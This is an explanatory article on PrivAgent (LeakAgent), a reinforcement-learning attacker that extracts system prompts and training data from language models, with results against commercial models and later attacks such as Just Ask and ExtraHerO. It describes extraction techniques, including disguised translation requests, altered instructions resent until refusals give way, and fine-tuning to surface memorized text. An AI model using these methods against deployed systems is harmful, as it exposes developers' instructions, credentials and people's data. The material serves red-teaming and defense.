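# PrivAgent (LeakAgent): a reinforcement-learning attacker that tests language models for privacy leaks

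## What PrivAgent is and how its attacker is trained

PrivAgent is an automated method for testing whether a large language model will reveal text it should withhold. It uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to turn one language model into an attacker that writes prompts against another. Nie, Wang, Yu and colleagues published the method in December 2024 in the paper *PrivAgent*. They then revised the paper, renamed the method LeakAgent, and published it at COLM 2025, the Conference on Language Modeling. Later papers may use only the newer name, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does.

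The method tests whether a language model leaks its system prompt or its training data. The system prompt contains the developer's hidden instructions, which come before the user's message and set how an application behaves. Language models also memorize some of the passages they train on, and training data extraction means making a model output them. These passages may contain personal details or writing that the developer had no right to redistribute.

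Developers also have practical reasons to protect the system prompt. It can contain much of the work that distinguishes their product from a competitor's, and anyone who has read an application's safety rules knows what they have to get around. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that the only perfect protection is to give the model no system prompt, which would leave it without the instructions it is meant to follow. Every application with a system prompt therefore carries some risk of leaking it, and the developer has to measure that risk.

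The risk extends beyond hobby projects to widely used coding agents. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes an attack called ToolLeak that recovered most of their system prompts, including role definitions, safety rules and instructions for using tools. The recovered text scored between 0.891 (for Claude Code) and 0.958 (for Cline) for similarity in meaning to the originals.

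Early attacks used handcrafted adversarial prompts, which are inputs that a person writes, usually by guesswork, to make the model reveal what it should withhold. Automated search methods such as PLeak came later, and testers can also adapt PromptFuzz, a tool built for a related problem. Nie and colleagues argued that automated attacks for other risks, such as toxic output and jailbreaks, do not carry over directly to privacy because the goals and set-ups differ. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any one of many forbidden answers, whereas a privacy attack has to make the model reproduce one particular text that the attacker has not seen.

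Training attackers with reinforcement learning has since become common. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) divides automated attacks on language-model agents into two main families: those that use reinforcement learning and those that search for prompts without training an attacker.

### What the attacker can see, and what it tries to maximize

PrivAgent assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can query the target model (the model under test) and read its answers but cannot see its weights. An ordinary customer of a commercial chatbot has the same access. Some other automated attacks also need the target's weights, which they use to calculate how each change to a prompt would shift the output.

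Write *d* for the secret text, *p* for the adversarial prompt and *u* for the target's answer. The goal is the prompt that makes the answer most like the secret:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; M(d, u)$$

Here *M* measures how similar two texts are. In a test for system prompt leaks, the target receives *d* as its system prompt and *p* as the user's message. In a test for training data leaks, *d* is a passage from the target's training data. Because the objective has the same form in both cases, the same training method can be used for both, though Nie and colleagues added a two-stage procedure for training data.

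Calculating *M(d, u)* requires the secret *d*. Developers testing their own application have it, but an outsider would have to train the attacker on secrets of their own choosing and hope that the resulting prompts also work on a secret they have never seen. Black-box access means that the attacker doesn't need the target's internals, but training still requires known secrets.

### One round of training

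The attack agent, meaning the language model that learns to write adversarial prompts, is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024 with downloadable weights. One round goes like this:

1. The attack agent receives a fixed starting input, the same in every round.
2. It writes an adversarial prompt of 15 to 64 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is very roughly 10 to 50 English words.)
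3. The target model receives the prompt and answers.
4. A scoring program compares the answer with the secret and calculates a reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the attack agent's weights, so that prompts with high rewards become more likely and prompts with low rewards less likely.

The target never changes and returns only text, which is all the black-box assumption requires. The attack agent never reads the target's answers. Its input is the same in every round, and whatever it has learned about the target is stored in its weights. The multi-turn attackers that *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* also covers, by contrast, interpret earlier results and use them to revise the next query.

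The algorithm in step 5 is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It keeps an estimate of the reward that the attack agent can currently expect, and compares each actual reward with that estimate. The difference is the advantage, *A*. Suppose the expected reward is 0.20 and a new prompt earns 0.61. The advantage is 0.41, and PPO raises the probability of the tokens that made up the prompt. If another prompt earns 0.05, its advantage is −0.15 and its tokens become less likely. (Real implementations estimate the advantage token by token, but the principle is the same.)

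"Proximal" refers to a brake on the size of each step. Let *r* be the probability that the updated agent gives to a token, divided by the probability that it gave before the update. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any *r* outside the stated range with the nearest end of the range. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a token from a good prompt stops earning credit once its probability has risen by 20%. Without the brake, a single lucky prompt could pull the whole agent towards itself before the agent had tried much else.

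### The reward

A reward of 1 when the target outputs the secret exactly and 0 otherwise would fail, because an untrained attack agent almost never extracts a complete secret and nearly every prompt would get 0. When all the rewards are 0, the expected reward and every advantage are also 0, which gives PPO no signal for updating the agent's weights. An exact-match reward also discards the most useful information available early in training, because a prompt that recovers 54 of 60 words gets the same reward as one that the target refuses.

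Nie and colleagues therefore built a graded score, which starts from the word edit distance, the fewest words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Suppose the secret is "Never reveal the discount code to customers" and the output is "Never tell the discount code to any customers". Replacing "tell" with "reveal" and deleting "any" turns the output into the secret, so the distance is 2.

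But models usually put an introduction before a leaked secret or a comment after it, and every extra word would count as an error if the whole output were compared with the secret. So the scoring program slides a window along the output, compares each stretch of text with the secret, and keeps the best match.

The distance then passes through a logarithm and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is WES, the paper's similarity score:

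$$\mathrm{WES} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}, \qquad x = -\ln(\text{distance}), \quad k = 5, \quad x_0 = 0.6$$

The formula as printed contradicts the paper's own examples. It takes the distance as a raw count of words, so at a distance of 1 the logarithm is 0 and WES is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. An output with a single wrong word would score almost nothing, as would any other imperfect copy, which would bring back the exact-match problem that a graded score is meant to solve.

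The formula makes sense if the distance is a fraction *f* of the secret's length. It then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{WES} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3} f^{5}}$$

For a secret of 60 words, the two readings give very different scores:

| Wrong words out of 60 | *f* | WES, distance as a fraction | WES, distance as a raw count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.017 | above 0.9999 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.9998 | below 0.0001 |
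| 15 | 0.25 | 0.98 | below 0.0001 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | below 0.0001 |
| 48 | 0.80 | 0.13 | below 0.0001 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.05 | below 0.0001 |

The division by the secret's length is inferred from the above and does not appear in the formula. Anyone relying on particular WES values should check which version of the formula the paper's linked code uses, if that code is still available.

On the fractional reading, a tester can easily mistake WES for the percentage of the secret that leaked. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a copy with 15 of its 60 words wrong still scores 0.98. It is steep in the middle and crosses 0.5 when about 55% of the words are wrong. It never quite reaches zero, so an output with nothing in common with the secret still scores about 0.05. For someone protecting a system prompt, the high score for a copy with a quarter of its words wrong is probably right, since a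 competitor could still use it. It would be more of a problem if the secret were a password or a telephone number, where one wrong word makes the copy useless.

The reward also includes a length term, with a weight of 0.1, that favors outputs about as long as the secret. Without it, a target that produced a thousand words containing the secret would score as well as one that gave the secret alone, because the sliding window ignores everything outside the best stretch. But the length term as printed is undefined when the two lengths are equal, which is the case when the target copies the secret perfectly. Working code has to handle this case separately, which is a second thing to look up before reproducing the method.

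To support their preference for WES, Nie and colleagues compared it with other similarity metrics on three example outputs, using human scores as the standard. Three examples can illustrate how the metrics differ, but they are far too few to show that WES matches human judgment in general, especially in difficult cases such as a faithful paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Because WES is based on word edits, it would count such a paraphrase as a failed attack even though the paraphrase reveals everything of value.

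How complete a leak appears can depend considerably on the metric. When *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* tested ToolLeak on the coding agent Cursor, the recovered text scored 0.949 for similarity in meaning, which suggests a near-complete leak. But the same text had a normalized edit distance of 0.375, where lower is closer, suggesting a fairly loose copy.

*PromptKeeper* argues that no reliable metric for partial leakage exists. It instead uses a statistical test of whether an answer looks more like what the model would produce with no system prompt or what it would produce if some of the prompt were leaking. This suits a defender who wants to stop every leak, however small. The test would be less suitable as PrivAgent's reward, because training an attacker requires a signal of whether it is getting closer to the whole text. Even a rough measure of how much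 leaked is more useful for that than a reliable test of whether anything leaked.

### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

Reinforcement learning tends to settle on the first thing that works. Once the attack agent finds a prompt with a decent reward, PPO makes the agent more likely to write that prompt, and soon it writes little else. A tester then has one adversarial prompt and doesn't know how many others would have succeeded. This is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to use the prompts for safety training, where variety matters.

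PrivAgent counters this in two ways. The first is to sample the opening tokens of each prompt at a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens come up more often. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The opening tokens matter most because the rest of the prompt has to fit them. A prompt that begins as a request for translation will continue quite differently from one that begins as an instruction about formatting. PrivAgent then lowers the temperature for the remaining tokens to keep the rest of the prompt coherent.

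The other device is a bonus of 0.2 for prompts that are unlike earlier successes. On the fractional reading of WES, and leaving the length term aside, a familiar prompt that extracts a 60-word secret perfectly scores 1.0. A new kind of prompt that gets 24 of the 60 words wrong scores 0.83, which the bonus would raise to 1.03. The attack agent can therefore get a higher reward for a new, partly successful attack than for repeating a perfect one, at least until the new approach also becomes familiar.

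Nie and colleagues ran an ablation in which they removed the diversity bonus, and results were about 10% lower. The bonus therefore seems to help the attack itself as well as the variety of its output, plausibly because an agent that keeps exploring is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre prompt. Since the effect is modest, most of the method's performance must come from elsewhere, probably from the graded reward, because training could hardly begin without one.

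### Cost and failed runs

Nie and colleagues say that training and testing take 4 to 6 hours in total, which is short enough for a developer to repeat them whenever the target model or its system prompt changes. Some later attackers need far more compute. According to *Agent Against Agent*, GPT-Red, which trains against a diverse set of defending agents, needs a compute budget comparable to that of fine-tuning a frontier model.

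The low price matters because a single run may not be enough. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that training fails with some random seeds. A seed is the number that determines all the random choices in a run, including which tokens the agent tries. The shape of the reward may be part of the reason for these failures, though this is a guess. If the target model refuses all the early prompts, the agent starts at the flat bottom of the WES curve, where going from 60 wrong words to 54 raises the score by just 0.03. With bad luck, it may never find a prompt that scores well enough for PPO to learn from.

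A run that extracts nothing can therefore mean either that the target is resistant or that the attacker never learned to attack. The reward curve from training helps to tell these apart, as does running the same seed against a target known to leak. A report that a model withstood PrivAgent should state how many seeds the testers ran and whether the attack agent's reward ever rose.

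## Testing system prompt extraction on commercial models

Nie and colleagues tested PrivAgent on six models that were widely used in 2024. Three had downloadable weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B) and three were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku). The scores show how much it helped to train an attacker in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to how easily a current product leaks.

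The system prompts came from awesome-ChatGPT-prompts, a public collection of short role descriptions, such as one telling the model to act as a novelist. Nie and colleagues used 88 for training and 58 for testing. They first grouped the prompts by meaning and kept each group within one set, so that near-duplicates could not appear in both. The two sets still share a format, however. The examples the paper prints all open with the same formula, and an attacker that learned to ask for text of that kind could lose its advantage on a system prompt written differently.

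Nie and colleagues ran each attack method on the training set and kept its five best adversarial prompts for the test. They sent each prompt to the target model ten times for every test secret, kept the answer most similar to the secret, and averaged the results over the 58 secrets and five prompts. This makes 2,900 answers per method and model.

Counting the best of ten tries raises the scores considerably. A prompt that works one time in five will work at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. Counting the best try is a fair way to model an attacker, who can always ask again, but the scores don't show what a single query would reveal. Averaging over five prompts lowers the scores. Someone with a list of handcrafted prompts would send them all and keep the best answer, but the test measures the average result of five.

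### The rival methods

The simplest baseline was a set of 11 handcrafted prompts that Nie and colleagues collected from earlier manual tests. These prompts need no training, and anyone can send them.

PromptFuzz has a language model randomly alter a set of existing prompts, then keeps the variants that score well and alters those again. It learns nothing general about what makes a prompt work, so later changes are no better informed than earlier ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* points out that PromptFuzz was designed to test prompt injection (overriding an application's instructions), so it is not an exact fit for testing prompt extraction.

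PLeak searches with gradients calculated from the target's weights, so Nie and colleagues could run it only on the three open models.

The PrivAgent paper introduces its own baseline, ReAct-Leak, in which GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt, looks at the result and revises the prompt. The attacking model's weights never change. This is the most informative comparison for PrivAgent because both methods use a language model to write the attack, but only PrivAgent trains that model.

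All the methods had the same limit on queries to the target, and the black-box baselines took about as long to run as PrivAgent. Nie and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with eight NVIDIA L40S graphics processors.

### Scores on the six models

The table gives the average WES for each method and model.

| Target model | Handcrafted | PromptFuzz | ReAct-Leak | PLeak | PrivAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
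| GPT-4o | 0.471 | 0.655 | 0.599 | n/a | **0.745** |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.311 | 0.392 | 0.498 | n/a | **0.640** |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.489 | 0.527 | 0.512 | n/a | **0.530** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.569 | 0.252 | 0.615 | 0.084 | **0.718** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.706 | **0.795** | 0.744 | 0.124 | 0.784 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.448 | 0.660 | 0.568 | 0.118 | **0.806** |

Nie and colleagues write that PrivAgent achieved the best result on every model, but in their own table PromptFuzz scores higher on Llama-3.1-70B, 0.795 to 0.784. On ROUGE, a standard measure of shared words and phrases, PrivAgent scores 0.730 on that model, practically the same as the handcrafted prompts' 0.729.

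The lead on Claude 3 Haiku is also too small to be meaningful. PrivAgent scored 0.530 and PromptFuzz 0.527, and with only 58 test secrets, chance could easily move an average by several hundredths. Even the handcrafted prompts came within 0.041 of PrivAgent. The large gains are on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, where PrivAgent beat the handcrafted prompts by 0.274 and 0.329. The gaps are similar under ROUGE, which matters because PrivAgent trained on WES and might have overfit to that metric.

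Nie and colleagues sometimes mislabel these averages as attack success rates. An average of 0.745 could come from many fairly good copies, or from near-perfect copies about three-quarters of the time and refusals otherwise.

PLeak extracted almost nothing. Nie and colleagues note that its designers had reported better results, and suspect that the newer target models explain the difference. PLeak's access to a model's weights did not make up for its weaker method of attack.

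### Moving an attack from one model to another

Sending thousands of training queries to a commercial service costs money and may attract attention, so an attacker may not want to do it. Nie and colleagues therefore took the prompts each method had found on one model and tried them on the other five without further training.

Prompts transferred poorly from open models to commercial ones. From Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, scores fell by 37.7% on average across methods and by 26.4% for PrivAgent. It is unclear whether PrivAgent's drop is measured from its score on Llama or its score when trained on GPT-4o. Either way, the transferred prompts would score about 0.53 to 0.55 on GPT-4o, still above the handcrafted prompts' 0.471, but with most of the benefit of training lost.

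When attacks were transferred from commercial models to open ones, the average loss was only 14.1%, and some attacks even improved. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the commercial models' stronger safety training, since a prompt that works against a well-defended model will usually work against a less defended one. Across all the model pairs where scores fell, PrivAgent lost 30.5% on average, compared with 39.4% for PromptFuzz and 38% for ReAct-Leak. Because of these losses, it is better to train on the actual target when possible.

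### The GPT Store test and its "100%"

The best-known result comes from 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store, where developers publish customized versions of ChatGPT. The applications' system prompts are secret, so Nie and colleagues could not train on them and reused attack prompts trained on GPT-4o (for PLeak, on Llama-3.1-8B). With no filter in front of the applications, PrivAgent succeeded on all 12, ReAct-Leak on 11, PromptFuzz on 10, the handcrafted prompts on 9 and PLeak on 2.

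The true system prompts were unknown, so researchers from outside the author team judged whether each output was related to the application. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in the six-model test. A logo-design chatbot could meet it by making up a plausible description of its job, without revealing any of its system prompt.

The example Nie and colleagues print, from a design application, is a reworded version of the instructions. It probably reflects a real leak, because it contains details that would be hard to guess, such as a 120-character limit on a summary. But such a rewording could have received a very low WES score. The "100%" therefore means that 12 outputs looked relevant to the judges, and doesn't establish that PrivAgent copied 12 system prompts.

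Twelve applications are also too few to rank the methods. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gives p ≈ 0.22 for 12 successes against 9, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Every method faced the same applications, so they can also be compared application by application, which gives p = 0.25. Even with 12 successes out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 74%. The results do show that PrivAgent beats PLeak, and that most of these applications probably leaked something to almost any competent attack.

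### What ordinary queries extract from 1,200 applications

A far larger survey suggests that handcrafted prompts were still enough for most applications in 2026. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications from each of six platforms (the GPT Store, Poe and four Chinese services). They collected adversarial queries from open security communities and sent each query ten times. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with rates between 81% and 93.5% on each platform.

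Yang and colleagues also lacked the true prompts, but they set a stricter standard than relevance. Where they could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least 7 of 10 repetitions and two researchers independently agreed that it was a leak. A model could produce the same false instructions seven times, so the developers' confirmations are stronger evidence. Still, the rate would remain high even if a fair number of the unconfirmed cases were mistaken.

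About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had told the model to keep its instructions private. Every leak revealed how the application worked, and 1.6% contained credentials or similar access details. One popular travel planner's system prompt contained the key to a paid mapping service, and anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a comparable result from Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to extraction. The handcrafted prompts' result in the GPT Store test, 9 out of 12 (75%), looks ordinary, or even slightly low, against these figures.

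Handcrafted prompts vary widely, and the crudest no longer work on well-trained models. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of five direct requests, from a polite question to an order to ignore all earlier instructions. All 160 queries failed, across eight models and four secret numbers. Queries that succeed today usually disguise the request as some other task.

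### Newer automated attacks

Automated attacks have also shifted, mostly towards agents that hold a conversation with the target and change their approach when it refuses. PrivAgent's attack agent cannot do this during an attack because it never reads the target's answers.

*Just Ask* is an attack of this newer kind. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, gave a coding agent 28 attack techniques that people had designed, half of them single messages and half sequences of messages. The agent learns which to use on each target by choosing the technique *s* with the highest value of

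$$\bar r_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where *r̄* is the technique's success rate so far, *n* the number of times the agent has tried it and *N* the total number of attempts. The second term favors techniques that the agent has hardly tried. Suppose that after 16 attempts one technique has succeeded in 6 of 8 tries and another has failed its only try. They score 1.58 and 2.35, so the agent gives the failed one another chance. No model weights change, which makes this much cheaper than PrivAgent's training.

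Zheng and colleagues report 100% success on 41 commercial models as of January 2026, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. But they counted an attack as successful if repeated extractions had an average similarity of at least 0.7. The extraction was verbatim for only one model (2%). For another 29% of models it recovered detailed rules, and for 68% it gave little more than the model's identity and general principles about being helpful and harmless. A model could repeat such principles consistently without having any hidden text to leak.

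Some evidence suggests that agreement indicates accuracy. In controlled tests with known prompts, agreement correlated at 0.94 with similarity to the real text, and the prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the one xAI had published. But 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. Because consistent answers can still be wrong, the 100% figure is no more reliable than PrivAgent's.

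The controlled comparison is more useful to a tester. Zheng and colleagues hid a known system prompt of 1,168 tokens in four models and allowed three attempts. Raccoon, a catalog of handcrafted prompts, scored 0.950 for similarity in meaning on DeepSeek V3 and 0.941 on Gemini Flash, compared with 0.752 and 0.812 for *Just Ask*. The two scored almost the same on Claude Sonnet 4, and *Just Ask* scored higher on GPT-4o, 0.727 to 0.701.

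On five production tools, with 15 attempts, *Just Ask* averaged 0.703 and Raccoon 0.606, although Raccoon still scored higher on Gemini CLI. Adding Raccoon's handcrafted prompts to the agent's own techniques raised the average to 0.724. The agent's advantage thus appeared mainly on harder targets and with more attempts.

PrivAgent was trained on short role descriptions, but a modern agent's system prompt can run to thousands of tokens of tool definitions and rules. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that a basic attack weakened steadily as prompts became longer and more structured. Their attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains and fills it in one part at a time. A language model compares each answer with the template and writes the next query to get what is missing.

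Li and colleagues tested ExtraHerO on 150 chatbot prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. It scored 75.1% for similarity in meaning, compared with 62.6% for the best rival, and recovered 30.9% of the important structural terms, compared with 20.0%. On six agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers, it scored 78% to 87% for similarity and recovered 4% to 77% of the structural terms. The rival attacks recovered none of these terms in 24 of 30 cases.

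ExtraHerO reconstructs a prompt more than it copies one. On the chatbots, simple direct requests scored higher on ROUGE, 18.3 to 16.5. In a printed example, it recovered an inventory bot's real functions and decision rules but added duties that weren't in the original, such as managing supplier reliability. That could be good enough for someone cloning the product, but a developer checking for a verbatim leak would need another test. Li and colleagues ran all the chatbot and agent tests of this new attack on GPT-4o, which is not a new target.

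### What the newest models withstand

Nevan, an audit that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues published in November 2026, covers current models. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, ordered the model to protect it, and counted only an exact copy as a leak. The attacker, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a researcher, extracted the code from 296 of the 363 models in a catalog frozen on October 6, 2026. Another 17 could not take part, mostly because they were unavailable or did not handle text, so the rate among the models that answered was 86%.

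The total was 300 models, including four released later. Techniques prepared before the agent began its own research succeeded against 234 of them, and a single request to translate the instructions into French accounted for 116 of those. The prepared techniques were tried first, on the easiest targets, but a short list of techniques evidently works on most commercial models. The agent then worked alone for about 5.5 hours and succeeded against another 59.

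After that, about 2,700 more conversations, with the researcher steering, produced only one more capture. The 50 models that did not reveal the code include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two of PrivAgent's original targets, both revealed it.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress that a model that held out resisted only the techniques they tried. A meaningless code may also be easier to protect than a long set of instructions, which the model has to follow and can easily paraphrase by accident. Even so, the newest models from the leading companies are clearly harder targets than those PrivAgent became known for attacking. Neither *Just Ask* nor ExtraHerO included PrivAgent in its comparisons, and Nevan did not use it, so none of the three shows how PrivAgent would perform on these models.

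### When a trained attacker is worth its cost

A developer should start with a varied list of handcrafted prompts, including requests for translation, paraphrase and reformatting, and send each one about ten times. Developers know their own system prompt, so they can measure any leak directly, without judges. If the handcrafted prompts extract the system prompt, as they probably will for most applications, the developer has no reason to spend hours training an attacker to confirm the leak.

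Training an attacker is worthwhile when the list of 11 handcrafted prompts fails or extracts only fragments. This was roughly the case with GPT-4o-mini, where the handcrafted prompts scored 0.311 and PrivAgent more than doubled that score. Training is also useful to a developer who needs many different adversarial prompts for safety training, since the list is too short for that purpose. However, the extra work may bring almost no improvement, as happened with Claude 3 Haiku.

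The case for using PrivAgent is weaker when an application is built on one of the newest models. Early refusals can stall PrivAgent's training, and in January 2026 *Just Ask* needed several turns of conversation for its 8 most resistant models. A tester could reasonably start with an agent that adapts during the conversation, and train PrivAgent only if the early rewards show that single prompts extract at least part of the secret.

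## Testing whether a model gives up its training data

In a system prompt test, the target model's input always contains the secret. Training data is harder to test because the tester doesn't know which of millions of texts the model has memorized. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that many models can reproduce only about 1% of their training data, even when the prompt supplies the 50 or so tokens that came just before. A tester who chose a text at random would usually choose one that the model can't reproduce.

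### Finding a memorized text, then copying it

PrivAgent trains the attack agent in two stages. Both require the target's training data, which Nie and colleagues put in a searchable database.

1. The agent writes prompts, the target answers, and a search checks whether each answer contains part of any text in the database. A match earns a reward, whichever text it comes from.
2. Once the search has turned up a promising text, training continues with that text as the only goal. The agent now receives the graded reward used for system prompts, so closer copies earn more.

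The first stage could still stall if no answer ever matched, so Nie and colleagues start the agent from strings of special symbols, which sometimes make a model output training text. These occasional successes give the training algorithm something to reinforce.

During the second stage, the reward rose from less than 0.2 to about 0.7. If WES measures errors as a fraction of the text's length, and we ignore the diversity bonus, a reward of 0.7 corresponds to a copy with 40% to 50% of its words wrong. The average could also come from a mixture of near-perfect copies and failures. The agent clearly improved, but the curve doesn't show that it usually recovered the whole text.

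### The OLMo experiment

Nie and colleagues ran the test on OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. They allowed each method 20,000 queries and counted an answer as a success if it matched something in the training data.

| Method | Attack success rate | Successful queries out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-a-word prompt | 0.04% | 8 |
| End-of-text tokens | 0.1% | 20 |
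| PrivAgent's starting prompt, without training | 0.1% | 20 |
| PrivAgent, stage one | 0.2% | 40 |
| PrivAgent, both stages | 5.9% | 1,180 |

The repeat-a-word prompt asks the model to repeat one word forever, in the hope that it will eventually output other text. The end-of-text prompt is 30 copies of the marker that shows a model where a document ends.

PrivAgent's total includes the queries it used for training, when many of its prompts were still poor. The 5.9% used in the comparison therefore probably understates the finished agent's success rate.

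The rival methods were weak, however. The repeat-a-word prompt became known for its success against ChatGPT, but it rarely works on open models. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that it extracted memorized text from two Pythia models in less than 0.05% of cases and from LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14%. The 0.04% on OLMo is about what one would expect given those results.

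Nie and colleagues call PrivAgent the first automated attack for extracting training data, but Nasr and colleagues had already automated both the prompting and the checking in 2023. They prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, which requires no trained attacker. In the 2025 paper, 9.64% of Llama 2 70B's answers to such snippets contained at least one memorized passage. PrivAgent's 5.9% was measured on a different model, OLMo, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Without the snippet baseline on OLMo, it is unclear whether training an attacker was worth the effort.

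Later work gives some evidence that reinforcement learning helps. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) reports that, on average, training a model with reinforcement learning reconstructed training text better than repeated sampling did, including text from the training mix of Olmo 3. The advantage depended on the metric, and on one dataset sampling alone recovered longer sequences shared with the original text.

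### One text many times, or many texts once

The 5.9% is the share of queries that succeeded, and several queries can extract the same text. Stage one produced about 40 matches. Stage two then tried to extract one chosen text, so nearly all of the other 1,140 successes could be the same passage. A tester who found one prompt that reliably extracted one sentence could send it 20,000 times and report a success rate near 100%.

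Nasr and colleagues had pointed out this problem in 2023. A model that repeats one memorized passage thousands of times seems to leak a lot, even though it reveals only that passage. They therefore also counted distinct passages, which can change which model looks worse. RedPajama 7B produced memorized text at nearly twice the rate of LLaMA 65B (1.44% of tokens against 0.79%), but LLaMA revealed slightly more distinct passages (2.93 million against 2.90 million).

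They applied the same measure to the GPT-3.5 Turbo version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published the model's training data, so they compared its answers with nine terabytes of text from public training sets. With $200 of queries, the repeat-a-word prompt extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages; the 2025 paper reports 27,171. More than 93% of the passages appeared only once. Automated tools, which make mistakes, found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 answers that had drifted off the task (9.5%). OpenAI has since blocked this attack.

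Nie and colleagues print three texts they extracted from OLMo. All three describe AWS Lambda, an Amazon service for running code, and none contains personal data. They all come from stage one, so the paper shows no text from the stage that produced almost all of the successes.

### How much text has to match

Nie and colleagues accept an answer that "(partially) matches" a training text, but they give no minimum length. Nasr and colleagues required an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. They chose this threshold by comparing newly written news articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

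Short matches can be badly misleading. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a later model in the same family, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after its training ended. Each test gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage to continue.

| Length of exact match | Match rate on training passages | Estimated false-positive rate, from the later passages |
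|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate was about a quarter of the match rate on training passages. The 50-token estimate of 0.04% comes from a single match, in a passage that contained text from the training data, so it is too high. Descriptions of a popular cloud service tend to share stock phrases, so if PrivAgent's search accepted short matches, some of its successes may be sentences that any capable model would write.

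Stage two has another difficulty, because searching for a prompt can sometimes make the model output text it never memorized. Cooper and colleagues used an existing prompt-search method to make Llama 2 13B output a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also produced a basketball player's remark from 2026, long after the model was trained.

PrivAgent is open to the same objection. Its reward depends only on the target's answer, so the attack agent could learn to write prompts that name the chosen text's topic or even include some of its phrases. A simple control would be to run stage two on a similar text that the target has never seen. If the reward again rose to 0.7, the original result would be weak evidence of memorization. Nie and colleagues do not describe such a control.

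### Extraction from commercial models

An outsider testing a commercial model usually lacks the training data that PrivAgent needs. Nie and colleagues propose training the agent on an open model, then using it on models with secret training data, but they report no results for this on a commercial model. It may not work well, because their system prompt attacks were much less effective when moved from open to commercial models.

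Fine-tuning has also made commercial models reveal training data. In late 2023 and early 2024, Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 passages that they had already extracted from it. The share of its answers containing memorized text, excluding passages from the fine-tuning data, rose from 0.29% to 23.73%. For GPT-4, the share rose from 0.97% to 20.46%. Safety training had evidently hidden the memorized text without removing it. This attack requires permission to fine-tune the target, which is more than black-box access.

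Books have become the main test of how much text a model can reproduce. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 and later Llama models had memorized some books ten times as thoroughly as the paper's worst-case estimates had predicted. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models. The researchers supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so they sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked.

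The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

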